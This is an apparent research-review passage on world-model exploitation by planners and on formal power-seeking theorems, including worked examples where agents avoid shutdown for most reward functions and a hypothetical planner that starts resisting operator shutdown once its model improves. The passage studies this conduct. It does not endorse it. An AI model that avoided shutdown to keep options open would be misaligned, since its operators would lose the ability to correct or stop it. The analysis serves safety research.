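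Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, deliberately searched for exploits. They trained a policy entirely inside a world model for a humanoid robot to grasp a box by its flexible handle and lift it off a table. First, people explored the model through a virtual reality headset to find situations it predicted badly. Then the researchers let a learning algorithm find policies that earned high rewards through errors in the world model or the reward model, ran those policies on the real robot, and trained the world model further on the results.

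They repeated this seven times, which supplied 4.4 of the model's 20.9 hours of training data. The model had 1.4 billion parameters, more than Kim's largest model, so size and many hours of ordinary data had not been enough to remove the exploits. The seven rounds suggest that fixing one set of errors left others for the next policy to find.

Collecting failures on real machines can be expensive or dangerous. Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, propose asking people to judge the model's predictions instead. Most people can't demonstrate how to operate a robot, but they can easily see that a predicted object has passed through a wall. A judge looks at two imagined transitions, A and B, and picks the more realistic one. Training then adjusts the world model to fit these choices, on the assumption that

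P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(ℓ_B − ℓ_A))

where ℓ is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each transition. The question has to be about realism. A judge who was asked which run better solves a maze might prefer the one that takes a shortcut through a wall, and training on that answer would make the exploit worse.

RENEW trains several copies of the model and concentrates the questions on situations where the copies disagree. Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested it on mazes with 1,600 labels. The figures below are the percentages of transitions that the model predicts correctly:

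| Maze size | Before | Questions spread evenly | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8 | 89.7 | 96.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6 | 93.2 | 97.2 |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8 | 92.3 | 94.4 |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9 | 93.2 | 94.9 |

The labels came from a program that knew the true mazes, so these results depend on error-free labels. Repair can also make a model less accurate. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, evenly spread questions raised the model's error from 0.038 to 0.043, while RENEW lowered it to 0.026.

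These experiments measure accuracy but don't test whether a planner can exploit the repaired models. A planner in a maze can exploit a single wall that the model treats as open, and at 97.2% accuracy about 1 in 36 transitions is still wrong. The worst-case error δ may not have fallen at all. Errors that look realistic are also hard to correct with preferences. Bhamidipaty and colleagues target only obvious violations, whereas many of the failing plans that Tian and colleagues studied appeared to end in ordinary states.

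### When better predictions do not improve planning

Kim found that more accurate models produced better policies, but results for planners that search at decision time are less consistent. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compares three trained versions of LeWorldModel on TwoRoom, a task of getting from one room to another through a door. Prediction error is given relative to assuming that nothing moves, so lower is better and 1 is no better than that assumption. When the planner had more time to reach the goal, the results were:

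| One-step prediction error | Planning success |
|---|---|
| 0.829 | 80% |
| 0.410 | 14% |
| 0.116 | 26% |

The least accurate of the three versions of the model was by far the best to plan with. One suggested explanation is that a more accurate model gives the planner a sharper score to follow, which leads it to choose nearly maximal actions that the score doesn't penalise until the end of the plan. But the versions also differ in how much of the past they take into account, which could explain the result just as well.

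*IMWM* (2026) tests the most accurate predictor possible by replacing the learned one with the environment's true dynamics, while keeping the encoder, the score and the amount of search the same. Planning barely improved, and it got worse on one task. False predictions about what actions do can't explain the remaining failures, which *IMWM* attributes to the search failing to find good plans.

The score may also be flawed. Sommer and Schilling prove that even with perfect predictions, the distance between the predicted latent state and the goal's latent state may not be meaningful. Multiplying one number in an exact world model's latent state by 10, and adjusting the encoder and predictor to match, leaves the model exact but makes differences in that number count 100 times as much in the squared distance. Stretching the latent state in different directions can make either of two goals look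 closer, unless both lie in the same or opposite directions from the current state.

In practice, how much this matters varies by task. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, took the 64 plans left at the end of a small search, carried out all of them, and asked how good the top-ranked one was. On their scale, 0 means that it was the best of the 64 and 1 means that it was no better than a random choice. They ranked the plans by predicted outcomes and then by real ones, using the same distance to the goal. For a released model called JEPA-WM, the results were:

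| Task | Ranked by predicted outcome | Ranked by real outcome |
|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | 0.61 | 0.06 |
| Wall | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Push-T | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| MetaWorld reach-wall | 0.94 | 0.83 |

On PointMaze, prediction errors caused nearly all of the loss, so a better predictor should help a lot. On Push-T (a block-pushing task, also written PushT), even perfect predictions would hardly improve the choice of plan. The objective that Jia and colleagues used did better on real outcomes, but Zhang and Li's test was harder because the search had already narrowed the 64 plans to similar ones.

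Developers can improve how a planner scores plans without changing the world model. Sommer and Schilling replaced latent distance to the goal with a learned estimate of the number of steps needed to reach it. On TwoRoom, with goals 100 steps away, this raised a sampling planner's success rate with LeWorldModel from 13.3% to 73.0%. But on a task with a two-jointed arm, it lowered the success rate from 98.7% to 88.0%.

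Model error is only one of several causes of failure for planners of this kind, and how much it contributes depends on the task. The argument's opening premise, that planners fail largely because they exploit model errors, holds for only some of these tasks.

### Predicted and actual returns

*Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) is one of the few papers that directly compare predictions with outcomes. Spieler and Behnke trained an agent to swing a two-link pendulum upright and recorded the gap between the return its model predicted and the return it earned. The gap was small throughout training, which they take as a sign that the agent may not be exploiting its model. They think this is probably because the agent plans only a short way ahead and replans after every step.

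The planner also searches very little. It takes five candidate plans from a learned policy and improves each with one gradient step, which takes 75 predictions per decision, compared with 120,000 for two other planners in the same comparison. Because it stays so close to its policy, it has few chances to find the model's errors. The agent also did poorly at the task, averaging 147 points out of a possible 1,000, so the small gap means only that its model accurately predicted poor results. The evidence comes from one task, with three training runs.

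With another type of world model, Spieler and Behnke's planner scored lower in some environments when it used longer horizons or more gradient steps. They suspect model error is the cause, especially when the planning horizon is longer than the one used to train the model.

They also tracked how an agent's value estimates changed as it trained on a difficult task in which a simulated dog learns to run. These are estimates of long-run reward, which the agent learns separately from its predictions of the next state. Early in training, an agent with a standard sampling planner overestimated its results, which is the usual sign of exploitation. By the end of training, the overestimation had disappeared, but the estimates were too low.

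### Varying search and model quality together

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that almost any imperfect model has some exploitable errors, so the practical question is whether models improve faster than planners get better at finding those errors. Researchers would need to vary both model quality and planner strength to find out.

Zhang and Li varied the search without changing the models. Their small search considered 320 plans and their large one 9,000. They also compared agents that carried out a single plan to the end with agents that replanned along the way. Success rates with JEPA-WM were:

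| Task | One plan, small search | One plan, large search | Replanning, large search |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | 61.8% | 77.1% | 91.0% |
| Push-T | 12.5% | 67.4% | 68.1% |
| Wall | 27.1% | 73.6% | 87.5% |

The larger search did better on every task, and the same was true of a second model, DINO-WM. Tian and colleagues' planner, by contrast, did worse on Wall when it searched for more than 11 rounds. The two results may be compatible, because Zhang and Li tested only two levels of effort, 5 rounds and 30, and also changed the number of plans per round. They could have missed a peak between those levels or a decline beyond the higher one. The models may also differ in how easy they are to exploit.

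The larger search did weaken the score's ability to tell plans apart. After the small search on PointMaze, the model's top-ranked plan succeeded in 56.2% of episodes, compared with 34.0% for a random plan from the final round. After the large search, the top-ranked plan succeeded in 75.7% and a random one in 76.9%. The score had led the search to good plans but could no longer identify the best of them.

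Replanning hides errors of this kind, because an agent that checks the real outcome after each step can recover from a bad choice. High task success is therefore weak evidence that a planner is not exploiting its model, particularly in tasks where mistakes are easy to correct. An agent that does well at those tasks may still do badly at tasks where one wrong action cannot be undone.

*How Much Planning Is Enough?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that planners could often do about as well with much less search than usual, and that the amount they needed differed between combinations of model and task. A comparison of two models at one level of search could therefore favour either model, depending on the level.

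Jia and colleagues came closest to varying both model quality and the amount of search. They lowered one model's numerical precision under a fixed search and, separately, enlarged the search with the model unchanged. A fuller test would train one type of world model at several sizes and on several amounts of data, plan with each version at many levels of search, and compare predicted with real outcomes in each case. None of these studies does that, so they don't settle whether planners that also search harder would exploit better models less.

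## What do the power-seeking theorems prove, and do they require optimal planning?

Even if better models did bring planners close to optimal behaviour, we would still need a reason to expect optimal planners to seek power. Turner and colleagues provide one by proving which actions are optimal for most reward functions in certain environments. Turner and Tadepalli later proved similar results for agents that needn't be optimal, which makes the theorems more applicable to the planners people build.

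### Measuring power

Turner and colleagues start with an environment whose transitions are fixed but which has no reward function yet. A reward function R then gives each state a number. The optimal value V*(s) is the most discounted reward that an agent starting in state s can expect under R. Averaging over many reward functions measures how useful the state is for goals in general:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [ V*(s) − R(s) ]

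The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent collects that reward for being in s, whatever it does next. The factor in front turns total reward, which can grow without limit as γ approaches 1, into an average per step.

Suppose each state's reward is an independent random draw between 0 and 1. An agent in a terminal state can never leave and collects the same reward forever, so the state's POWER is the average draw, 1/2. If the agent can either stay where it is or move to one other state and remain there, it gets the better of two draws, which averages 2/3. With n such states to choose from, POWER is n/(n + 1). If the agent can visit a neighbouring state but must come straight back, POWER is 7/12 for γ close to 1, because the agent can collect the neighbour's reward only every other step.

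One action seeks more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to states with at least as much POWER. If the agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the states' POWER differs by at most 1 − γ, or 0.01 at an effective horizon of 100 steps. Large losses of POWER therefore come from actions that are hard to reverse, such as entering a shutdown state.

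POWER also depends on which reward functions go into the average. If the only one included gives reward for being switched off, the off state has the most POWER. To say that being off generally gives an agent less power, Turner and colleagues needed a comparison that didn't depend on choosing a particular set of reward functions.

### What "most reward functions" means

They solved this by comparing each reward function with versions of itself that shuffle which state gets which reward. All the reward functions these shuffles produce make up the orbit of the original.

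A statement then holds for "most" reward functions if it is true for at least half the members of every orbit, ignoring ties, so "most" can mean exactly half. The definition also counts every rearrangement equally, although designers may be much more likely to choose some than others.

Turner and Tadepalli illustrate the counting with a simplified Pac-Man. A ghost waits on the left, so going left means death. Going right lets Pac-Man finish the game at either a cherry or an apple. If the three outcomes have rewards of 10, 5 and 0, there are six ways to assign them:

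| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Death |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Death |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

Survival is better in four of the six reward assignments. The same result follows without listing them. In any assignment where death has the highest reward, swapping death's reward with the cherry's makes the cherry best, and swapping it with the apple's makes the apple best. Each assignment that favours death therefore produces two that favour survival, and no two starting assignments produce the same one.

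The 2021 theorems guaranteed only that at least half of the reward functions in each orbit favour the larger set of options. Turner and Tadepalli proved a stronger version, in which that share grows with the relative size of the larger set. If a surviving Pac-Man could reach 999 outcomes, death would be best in only one of every 1,000 ways of assigning rewards to outcomes. They suggest that in the full game perhaps only one reward function in a million would make immediate death optimal.

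### Why agents that maximise average reward avoid shutdown

The main theorem of the 2021 paper, Theorem 6.13, covers agents that maximise their average reward per step over an unlimited future, which corresponds to γ = 1. For a given reward function, this average depends only on the share of time the agent eventually spends in each state, so rewards collected before it settles into one state or a cycle of several make no difference.

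The theorem compares a larger and a smaller set of long-run patterns of state visits, under two conditions. First, swapping the labels of some states must turn every pattern in the smaller set into a pattern in the larger one. Second, any other pattern that could be the best for some reward function must share no states with the patterns in these two sets. Then, for most reward functions, a policy that maximises average reward is at least as likely to end up in the larger set as in the smaller one.

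Corollary 6.14 applies this to any single state in which the agent can remain forever. If the agent can reach at least one other such state, most reward functions favour some long-run pattern other than staying in the first. The corollary implies only that the agent tends not to stay in the first state, so it may still pass through. A robot, for example, might pause in the centre of a room on its way somewhere else.

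A terminal state is different because an agent that enters it can't leave. If shutdown is a terminal state, an agent that tends not to end up there also tends not to enter it. The proof relies on shutdown being one long-run outcome among several, and doesn't assume that the agent values its own survival.

Turner and colleagues infer that agents maximising average reward would generally prevent people from deactivating them, if they physically could. This goes a little beyond the theorem, which includes no people and treats the off state as just another state the agent can enter. They also conjecture that for γ near 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* argues that the theorems don't show agents would seek enough power to cause a catastrophe.

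### What the environment has to be like

The 2021 theorems assume a finite environment in which the agent can see the full state. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) notes that power-seeking theorems in general rely on substantial assumptions about the agent's situation. Some matter particularly for planners, including assumptions about how reliably the agent can bring about an outcome and how far ahead it looks.

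More options don't help if the agent can't rely on them. Suppose going left leads to outcome X for certain, while going right offers two gambles. One gives Y with a 60% chance and Z with a 40% chance, and the other reverses the odds. The rewards are 10, 9 and 0, in some order. If X has the 10, left is best. If X has the 9, the better gamble on the right has an expected reward of only 6, so left is still best. Right is best only when X has the 0. So left is best in four of the six possible reward assignments, even though it leads to one outcome and right offers a choice of two gambles.

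The theorem doesn't apply here, because relabelling states can't turn a certain outcome into a gamble. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness makes the theorem's symmetry condition hard to meet. If each gamble delivered its likelier outcome 95% of the time, going right would be better in four of the six assignments, since 9.5 is more than 9. The proof still wouldn't apply, because the symmetry wouldn't be exact, but the tendency it describes would return. So an agent can come to favour the side with more options just because its control over outcomes improves.

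The discount factor matters because the benefits of keeping options open often come late. Suppose an agent can enter a terminal state at once, or walk down a corridor of 50 states and then choose one of 1,000 places to stay forever. Each state's reward is again an independent, uniform draw between 0 and 1. The chance that the corridor is optimal works out as

1/2 + γ⁵⁰ × (1000/1001 − 1/2)

| Effective horizon | Chance that the corridor is optimal |
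|---|---|
| 10 steps | 50.3% |
| 100 steps | 80.2% |
| 1,000 steps | 97.5% |
| Unlimited | 99.9% |

An agent with a horizon of 10 steps is almost indifferent between the corridor and shutdown, because it gives very little weight to the thousand options at the far end. A planner that looks only 6 to 14 steps ahead, like the best ones in *HaM-World*, would have little reason to avoid shutdown to keep distant options, unless it also had a learned estimate of their value.

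Turner and colleagues also prove a result that holds at every discount factor, provided that everything the agent could do after one action has an exact counterpart after the other, including the steps along the way. An immediate shutdown and a corridor of 50 states don't match step for step, so the result doesn't cover this example. They also prove that an action that strictly seeks POWER when the discount factor is 1 still does so when it is just below 1, but they leave for future work whether such actions also remain optimal for most reward functions.

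Even at γ = 1, an action that leads to more POWER can be less likely to be optimal. In one of the paper's examples, going north leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4, and going north-east leads to one with 2/3. But when rewards are independent and uniform, north is optimal with probability 1/3 and north-east with probability 2/3. Every worthwhile long-run pattern available after north-east is also available after north, but for most reward functions north is a detour.

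The conclusions about power are safest when the agent chooses between actions that lead to separate sets of long-run patterns, and one set contains a copy of the other. In such a choice, the same action tends both to seek POWER and to be optimal. Turner and colleagues think such choices are reasonably common where actions are irreversible. A choice about shutdown can be one of them.

### Replacing optimality with retargetability

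In the Pac-Man example, the count depends on the agent's choice changing when two rewards are swapped. Optimal agents have this property, called retargetability, and so do many non-optimal agents. Turner and Tadepalli build their theorems on it.

Let θ be whatever sets the agent's objective, such as a list of rewards, and let p(A | θ) and p(B | θ) be the probabilities that the agent brings about an outcome in set A and in set B. In Pac-Man, A might contain only death, while B contains the cherry and the apple. The agent's decision procedure is retargetable from A to B if a single way of rearranging θ turns every θ that makes A more likely than B into one that makes B more likely than A.

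The stronger version of the definition requires n such rearrangements. Each must turn every θ that favours A into a permitted setting of θ that favours B. No two results may be the same, whether they come from different rearrangements or different starting points.

The main theorem is that every orbit then contains at least n times as many settings that favour B as settings that favour A. To prove this, suppose k settings in an orbit favour A. Each of the n rearrangements turns them into k different settings that favour B, and no two rearrangements produce the same setting, so at least n × k settings in the orbit favour B.

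Nothing in the proof requires the agent to choose well. Applying several decision rules to the six Pac-Man assignments shows how little the count depends on pursuing reward:

| How the agent picks an outcome | Survival likelier | Death likelier | Equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the highest reward | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Takes the lowest reward | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Favours higher rewards, but with some randomness | 4 | 2 | 0 |
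| Picks at random among rewards of at least 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Picks at random among all three | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Always dies | 0 | 6 | 0 |

Only the rule that always picks death isn't retargetable from death to survival in the table. The rule that accepts any reward of at least 3 models an agent that doesn't try very hard, and it never makes death more likely than survival. Turner and Tadepalli prove that the tendency holds for any decision rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the available outcomes, provided the larger set contains enough copies of the smaller one. Such rules include drawing a few outcomes at random and taking the best of them, which is a very crude form of planning.

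An agent following these rules can choose badly among outcomes, but the theorems still assume that it can bring about the one it chooses. Picking a random outcome and then achieving it is very different from pressing random buttons. A Pac-Man that pressed random buttons would probably run into a ghost quite soon.

Learning algorithms can also qualify before they have learned everything. One of the paper's examples tries five actions with fixed rewards over 100 trials. With probability ε it explores, and otherwise it repeats whatever has looked best so far. If one action has the highest reward, the algorithm ends up choosing it with probability at least

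1 − (1 − ε/4)¹⁰⁰

For ε = 0.1, the bound guarantees about 92%. After five trials it would guarantee only 12%, so the argument for retargetability depends on giving the algorithm enough time to try its options.

### Montezuma's Revenge

An agent can be retargetable over its actions without being retargetable over their consequences. In Montezuma's Revenge, for example, the player starts on a platform and can move up, down, left or right, or jump. If the agent will die unless it immediately climbs down the ladder, the other four actions all lead to the same consequence, death.

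Four of the five possible first actions lead to death. If the reward depends on the first action, an agent that picks the best-rewarded action will die under most reward assignments. If the reward in the same environment depends instead on where the agent ends up, most of the available outcomes require it to survive, so an agent that can reach them tends to go down the ladder. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over actions less worrying than retargetability over final outcomes, but also less useful in practice.

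Their main example rewards the agent for the items it holds at the end of an episode:

reward = a × keys + b × swords + c × torches + d × amulets

A designer chooses the four weights. The first room contains only a key, so an agent that stays there can finish with either a key or nothing. An agent that can explore the whole level could finish with only a sword, only a torch or only an amulet. Swapping the key's weight with each of the other three gives three rearrangements that make a reward maximiser leave the room. For positive weights, leaving is therefore favoured at least three times as often as staying.

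Turner and Tadepalli infer from published results, in which DQN scored zero, that it doesn't pick up even the key in the first room. Only items bring reward, so DQN receives zero reward at every step, and changing the reward weights can't retarget it.

An algorithm could be retargetable without mastering the level. If it could explore only the three rooms to the right of the first, it could still finish with a key, a sword, both or neither. Turner and Tadepalli argue that if a policy trained by such an algorithm stays in the first room, the key must have a greater weight than the sword, and swapping the two weights would make the policy fetch the sword. They expect Go-Explore to be even more retargetable. They base these claims on each algorithm's known capabilities and did not test them by training any of the algorithms with different weights.

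They speculate that more impressive algorithms will be more retargetable, because people value methods that can handle many tasks. An algorithm that can only train agents to clean rooms is less useful than one that can train them for whatever task a designer chooses. Switching between tasks requires switching between outcomes, so more useful algorithms should tend to be more retargetable. They also conjecture that, under mild conditions, if a procedure improves towards one that tends to seek power, it will develop that tendency before it gets there.

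They expect sufficiently powerful planning algorithms to be retargetable "insofar as they can reliably find high-scoring item configurations". A planner that exploits errors in its model may not meet that condition.

### Planners that exploit their models

Neither paper analyses a planner whose model is wrong. What follows is an inference from their definitions, not a published result.

A planner built around a world model is easy to retarget in the sense that a designer can give it a new goal without retraining it. If the model represents many outcomes that require staying switched on and few that don't, the theorems suggest that under most goals the planner will choose plans that it predicts will keep it running. But this result concerns predicted outcomes, and it applies to real ones only if the plans work as predicted.

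In the simplified Pac-Man, suppose the model predicts that one plan reaches the cherry and another reaches the apple. In reality, each plan works with probability s and otherwise ends in death. The planner takes one of these plans in four of the six reward assignments and goes straight to the ghost in the other two. In the model, survival wins four to two whatever the value of s. In the real game, the count depends on how often the plans work:

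| Chance s that a fruit plan works | Assignments where survival is likelier | Average chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 of 6 | 0% |
| 40% | 0 of 6 | 27% |
| 60% | 4 of 6 | 40% |
| 100% | 4 of 6 | 67% |

By the formal definition, the planner suddenly becomes retargetable over real outcomes once s passes 50%, although its average chance of survival rises smoothly. A small improvement in the model could therefore change what the theorem implies about a planner without much changing its behavior. A large improvement that leaves s below 50% can also change the planner's behavior substantially without changing the count.

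The imagined grasps that Sommer and Schilling found, in which the gripper missed the cube, are a practical example. If a designer changed the goal position during such an error, the planner would find a plan that moves the imagined cube there, but the real cube would stay where it was. The planner's choices are therefore retargetable over predicted cube positions, while their effects on the real cube are not. More accurate predictions could make the real effects retargetable too, without any change to the planner or its objective.

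A single planner can also be retargetable over some real outcomes while failing at others. In the imagined grasp, the arm may still go wherever the planner sends it, because the model can be accurate about the arm and wrong about the cube. Similarly, model errors could make a planner fail at its main task while it still correctly predicts which actions would keep it switched on. Exploiting model errors prevents power-seeking only if the model is wrong about the actions that would gain or preserve power, or if its other errors happen to lead the planner away from those actions.

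## Does a planner with an accurate model act like an optimal one?

The simulation lemma limits how much reward a planner can lose through model error, but the power-seeking theorems are about which actions agents choose. The argument about power therefore also needs a reason to expect near-optimal planners to choose the same actions as optimal ones.

### When small errors leave the choice unchanged

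A planner will always pick the best plan if its errors in rating plans are smaller than half the gap in value between the best plan and the runner-up, as in Lu and colleagues' work on visual world models. If the two plans are worth 10 and 8, for instance, errors below 1 leave the best plan rated above 9 and all the others below 9. *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (2026) applies the same condition to single states, where an error of size Λ can change the chosen action only if the gap between the best action and the runner-up is at most 2Λ.

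This helps explain why agents often perform better than the accuracy of their value estimates suggests. Farahmand proves in *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning* that the loss is at most proportional to the largest error raised to the power 1 + ζ, where ζ is higher in environments with fewer small gaps. If ζ is 1, halving the largest error cuts this limit to a quarter. Developers can also widen the gaps in an agent's value estimates. *Increasing the Action Gap* (2015) does this with a modified learning rule that preserves optimal behaviour, and reports much better performance.

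Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, works out how accurate a world model has to be for a planner that picks from a finite list of policies. With total reward scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the planner is certain to pick an optimal policy if

η < Δ² / (2κ ln 2)

Here η is the model's average prediction error per training episode, in bits, above an ideal predictor's. Δ is the gap in value between the best policies and the next best. κ is the largest ratio of how often any policy on the list reaches a situation to how often the training data did. If Δ is 0.1 and κ is 1, η must be below about 0.007 bits. For the same κ, dividing Δ by 10 divides this limit by 100.

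κ can be enormous. In one of Suwandi's examples, the training data come from random choices between two actions, made many times in a row. With 20 choices there are about a million possible sequences. The model correctly predicts that all but one of them pay off half the time. The remaining sequence pays off a quarter of the time, but the model predicts three quarters. The model's average error is less than a millionth of a bit, and the planner still picks the one bad sequence.

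The size of the gap also depends on when the agent chooses. Suppose operators try to switch an agent off in one episode out of 1,000, and avoiding shutdown in that episode is worth 6 more than accepting it. Averaged over all episodes, a policy that avoids shutdown is worth only 0.006 more than an otherwise identical one that accepts it, so choosing a policy by its average score could easily select the lower-scoring one. But a planner that replans when the operators try to switch it off faces the full gap of 6, so it can make the better-rewarded choice even with a much less accurate model.

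### When two plans are almost equally good

Even a very accurate model can lead a planner to the wrong choice when two actions are almost equally good. Suppose a safe action succeeds 50% of the time and a risky one 49%, but the model predicts 51% for the risky one. The planner takes the risky action, which lowers its chance of success by one percentage point. Suwandi uses an example of this form to show that, however small the model's error, there is some environment where the actions are close enough in value for the planner to choose wrongly.

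A planner loses little reward by confusing two actions. *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) points out that the loss is small when the actions are close in value, and that an agent rarely confuses them when they are far apart. The larger losses occur in between, when the difference in value is about as large as the errors in the agent's estimates.

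But if an objective assigns nearly the same reward to the agent staying on and being switched off, the planner loses little reward either way, while its operators may care a great deal which it chooses. Another of Suwandi's examples has two equally likely environments with opposite rewards. Each of two actions earns a reward of 1 in one environment and nothing in the other, so both have an expected value of 1/2. The slightest error determines which action the planner takes, and although this doesn't change the expected reward, it determines whether the planner succeeds or fails completely in each environment.

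When plans are nearly tied, model errors could even favour staying on. Suppose one plan accepts shutdown and 999 keep the agent running, all 1,000 are equally good, and the model's errors are independent and drawn from the same distribution. The planner will then rate accepting shutdown highest only once in 1,000 times on average, because there are more chances to overrate one of the other plans. This resembles the counting argument behind retargetability, with random errors in place of rearranged rewards. The effect would be weaker if the errors were correlated. If all 999 plans had the same error, the planner would be equally likely to favour shutdown or staying on.

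Small gaps also affect safeguards that depend on an agent's own value estimates. Golden Handcuffs, a 2026 proposal by Aram Ebtekar and Michael Cohen, has an agent hand control to a mentor when the most it expects to achieve falls to a set threshold. Suwandi asks when an agent with an approximate model would hand over control in the same situations as one with an ideal predictor. If the possible returns run from −L to 1, the two are certain to agree when the ideal estimate is further from the threshold than

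(L + 1) × b + ζ

where b limits how far the model's probabilities for whole episodes can be from the ideal ones, and ζ is now the most by which the planner's search can fall short. With L = 9, b = 0.02 and ζ = 0.1, the estimate has to be at least 0.3 away. Designers can avoid missed handovers by raising the threshold by (L + 1) × b, at the cost of some unnecessary ones. Even perfect agreement about when to hand over control doesn't make the agent safe the rest of the time, because the two agents may still choose different actions when neither hands over.

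### Exploitation can end before shutdown avoidance begins

A planner may stop exploiting its model's errors at one level of accuracy and start avoiding shutdown at another. The following hypothetical example illustrates this.

Suppose an agent has done part of a task when its operators try to switch it off. Accepting shutdown is worth 4, and the agent's model predicts this correctly. Avoiding shutdown would let the agent finish the task, which is worth 10, but a model with error e (between 0 and 1) predicts only 10(1 − e). The model also predicts a value of 5e for a phantom shortcut, a quick way to finish that doesn't exist in reality and is worth 0.

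| Model error e | Accept shutdown | Avoid shutdown | Phantom shortcut | Planner's choice | Real reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 1 | 4.5 | Phantom shortcut | 0 |
| 0.7 | 4 | 3 | 3.5 | Accept shutdown | 4 |
| 0.3 | 4 | 7 | 1.5 | Avoid shutdown | 10 |

The planner stops taking the phantom shortcut when e falls below 0.8, but it doesn't start avoiding shutdown until e falls below 0.6. Between those values, it no longer exploits errors in its model and still lets its operators switch it off. Someone who tested it only in this range might conclude that better models make planners more capable and more compliant.

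If the model predicts 20e for the phantom shortcut instead of 5e, there is no middle stage in which the planner is competent and accepts shutdown. The planner takes the shortcut until e falls to 1/3 and avoids shutdown from then on. If the prediction is c × e, the middle stage exists only when c is less than about 6.7. Whether developers get this stage therefore depends on how much the model overrates phantom shortcuts compared with how much it underrates avoiding shutdown.

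The example also shows that the half-gap condition can be much stricter than necessary. The best plan is truly worth 6 more than the next, so the condition requires every error to be below 3, which here means e must be below 0.3. But the planner chooses the best plan whenever e is below 0.6, because the model underrates avoiding shutdown without overrating the alternatives enough to change the choice.

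In practice, the two errors needn't shrink together. A planner that tries the phantom shortcut gets nothing, and training on that result would correct the prediction. But it gets no such evidence about plans it has rejected. In one of Suwandi's examples, an agent always takes a safe action that succeeds half the time. Its model is exactly right about that action but predicts that another will succeed 10% of the time, when the true figure is 90%. Because the planner never tries the better action, more data of the same kind would never correct the mistake. Training on a planner's own failures could therefore remove phantoms while leaving good plans underrated, which would lengthen the middle stage. Data from other sources could shorten it.

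### Power for an agent that is still learning

Learning can also change which choice gives an agent more power, as in the example from Turner and colleagues with two endings on the left and three on the right. They introduce the example by observing that some policy would have you pick the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say that you have the power to win the lottery. Ordinary POWER would count this as power because it assumes that the agent can always find the optimal policy.

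They therefore define a version of POWER based on the best policy the agent knows about. A function called pol takes a reward function and returns that policy. The agent's suboptimal POWER is the reward per step that these policies would earn, averaged over many reward functions. If pol always returns an optimal policy, this is the same as ordinary POWER.

With the same random rewards as before, this rule gives the POWER values below for each stage of learning. The two rare endings, both on the right, are the ones that the agent is very unlikely to find by chance. The last column follows from where the best known ending is likely to be:

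| What the agent knows | POWER at the start | POWER after going left | POWER after going right | Chance that it goes left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| All but the two rare endings | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Everything | 5/6 | 2/3 | 3/4 | 2/5 |

Once the agent finds the two rare endings, the right side gives it more power than the left, and it will probably switch from going left to going right. If it goes left before then, it is choosing the side where it can achieve more with what it knows, though an observer who knew the whole environment might think it was giving up power. Its earlier behaviour would be a poor guide to what it would do later, even though its objective stayed the same.

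This agent's knowledge is incomplete but never false, so it overlooks some endings but doesn't pursue any that don't exist. A planner that exploits errors in its model can do worse than an agent that knows nothing, as the controller trained in the least random copy of Doom did. More learning could therefore lower a planner's suboptimal POWER before raising it, if the model came to include nonexistent endings before it had enough accurate knowledge for the planner to avoid them.

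### Could the tendency appear before the planner is optimal?

Turner and Tadepalli make a conjecture about decision procedures that improve with training or computation. Let pₜ be such a procedure after t steps, and suppose that, for every setting of the objective, its choices approach those of a final procedure p. Suppose also that p favours outcomes in set B over those in set A for at least n times as many settings as the reverse. They expect that, "under rather mild conditions", pₜ has the same tendency at every step after some finite time T. They don't prove this or say what the conditions are.

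Their example is value iteration, an algorithm that starts with a guess at each state's value and repeatedly updates it using the values of the states that can come next. It eventually finds an optimal policy, and optimal policies tend to seek power. If the conjecture is right, value iteration would also tend to produce power-seeking policies after a long but finite run, whatever the initial guess.

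The conjecture is easy to prove when there are finitely many settings and p is never indifferent between A and B. For each setting, there is a time after which pₜ always favours the same set as p. After the latest of these times, the counts for pₜ and p are identical.

Ties make an extra condition necessary. Suppose that p always gives death and survival equal chances, while pₜ gives death a probability of 1/2 + 1/t. Death is never more likely than survival under p, whatever the setting, so p meets the formal definition of tending towards survival. But under pₜ, death is more likely in every setting, however large t is. Near-ties cause another problem if there are infinitely many settings. Each may resolve in a finite time, but for any given T, some could take longer.

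Proving the conjecture under realistic conditions would still leave T unknown, and T could be longer than developers ever train or run a system. The conjecture also applies only to procedures that approach a procedure that tends to seek power. Perfecting the world model doesn't guarantee that a planner will do so, because it can fall short of optimal behaviour for other reasons.

### What remains when the model is exact

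Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2020), in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning*, separate these reasons for a common type of planner. It searches for the best plan over the next H steps and uses a value function, a learned estimate of future reward, to score the state in which each plan ends. Compared with an optimal policy, it loses at most

2 / (1 − γᴴ) × [ M + S/2 + γᴴ × V ]

M is the contribution of model error, S is how far the search falls short of the best H-step plan, and V is the largest error in the value function. An exact model makes M zero but does not change S or V.

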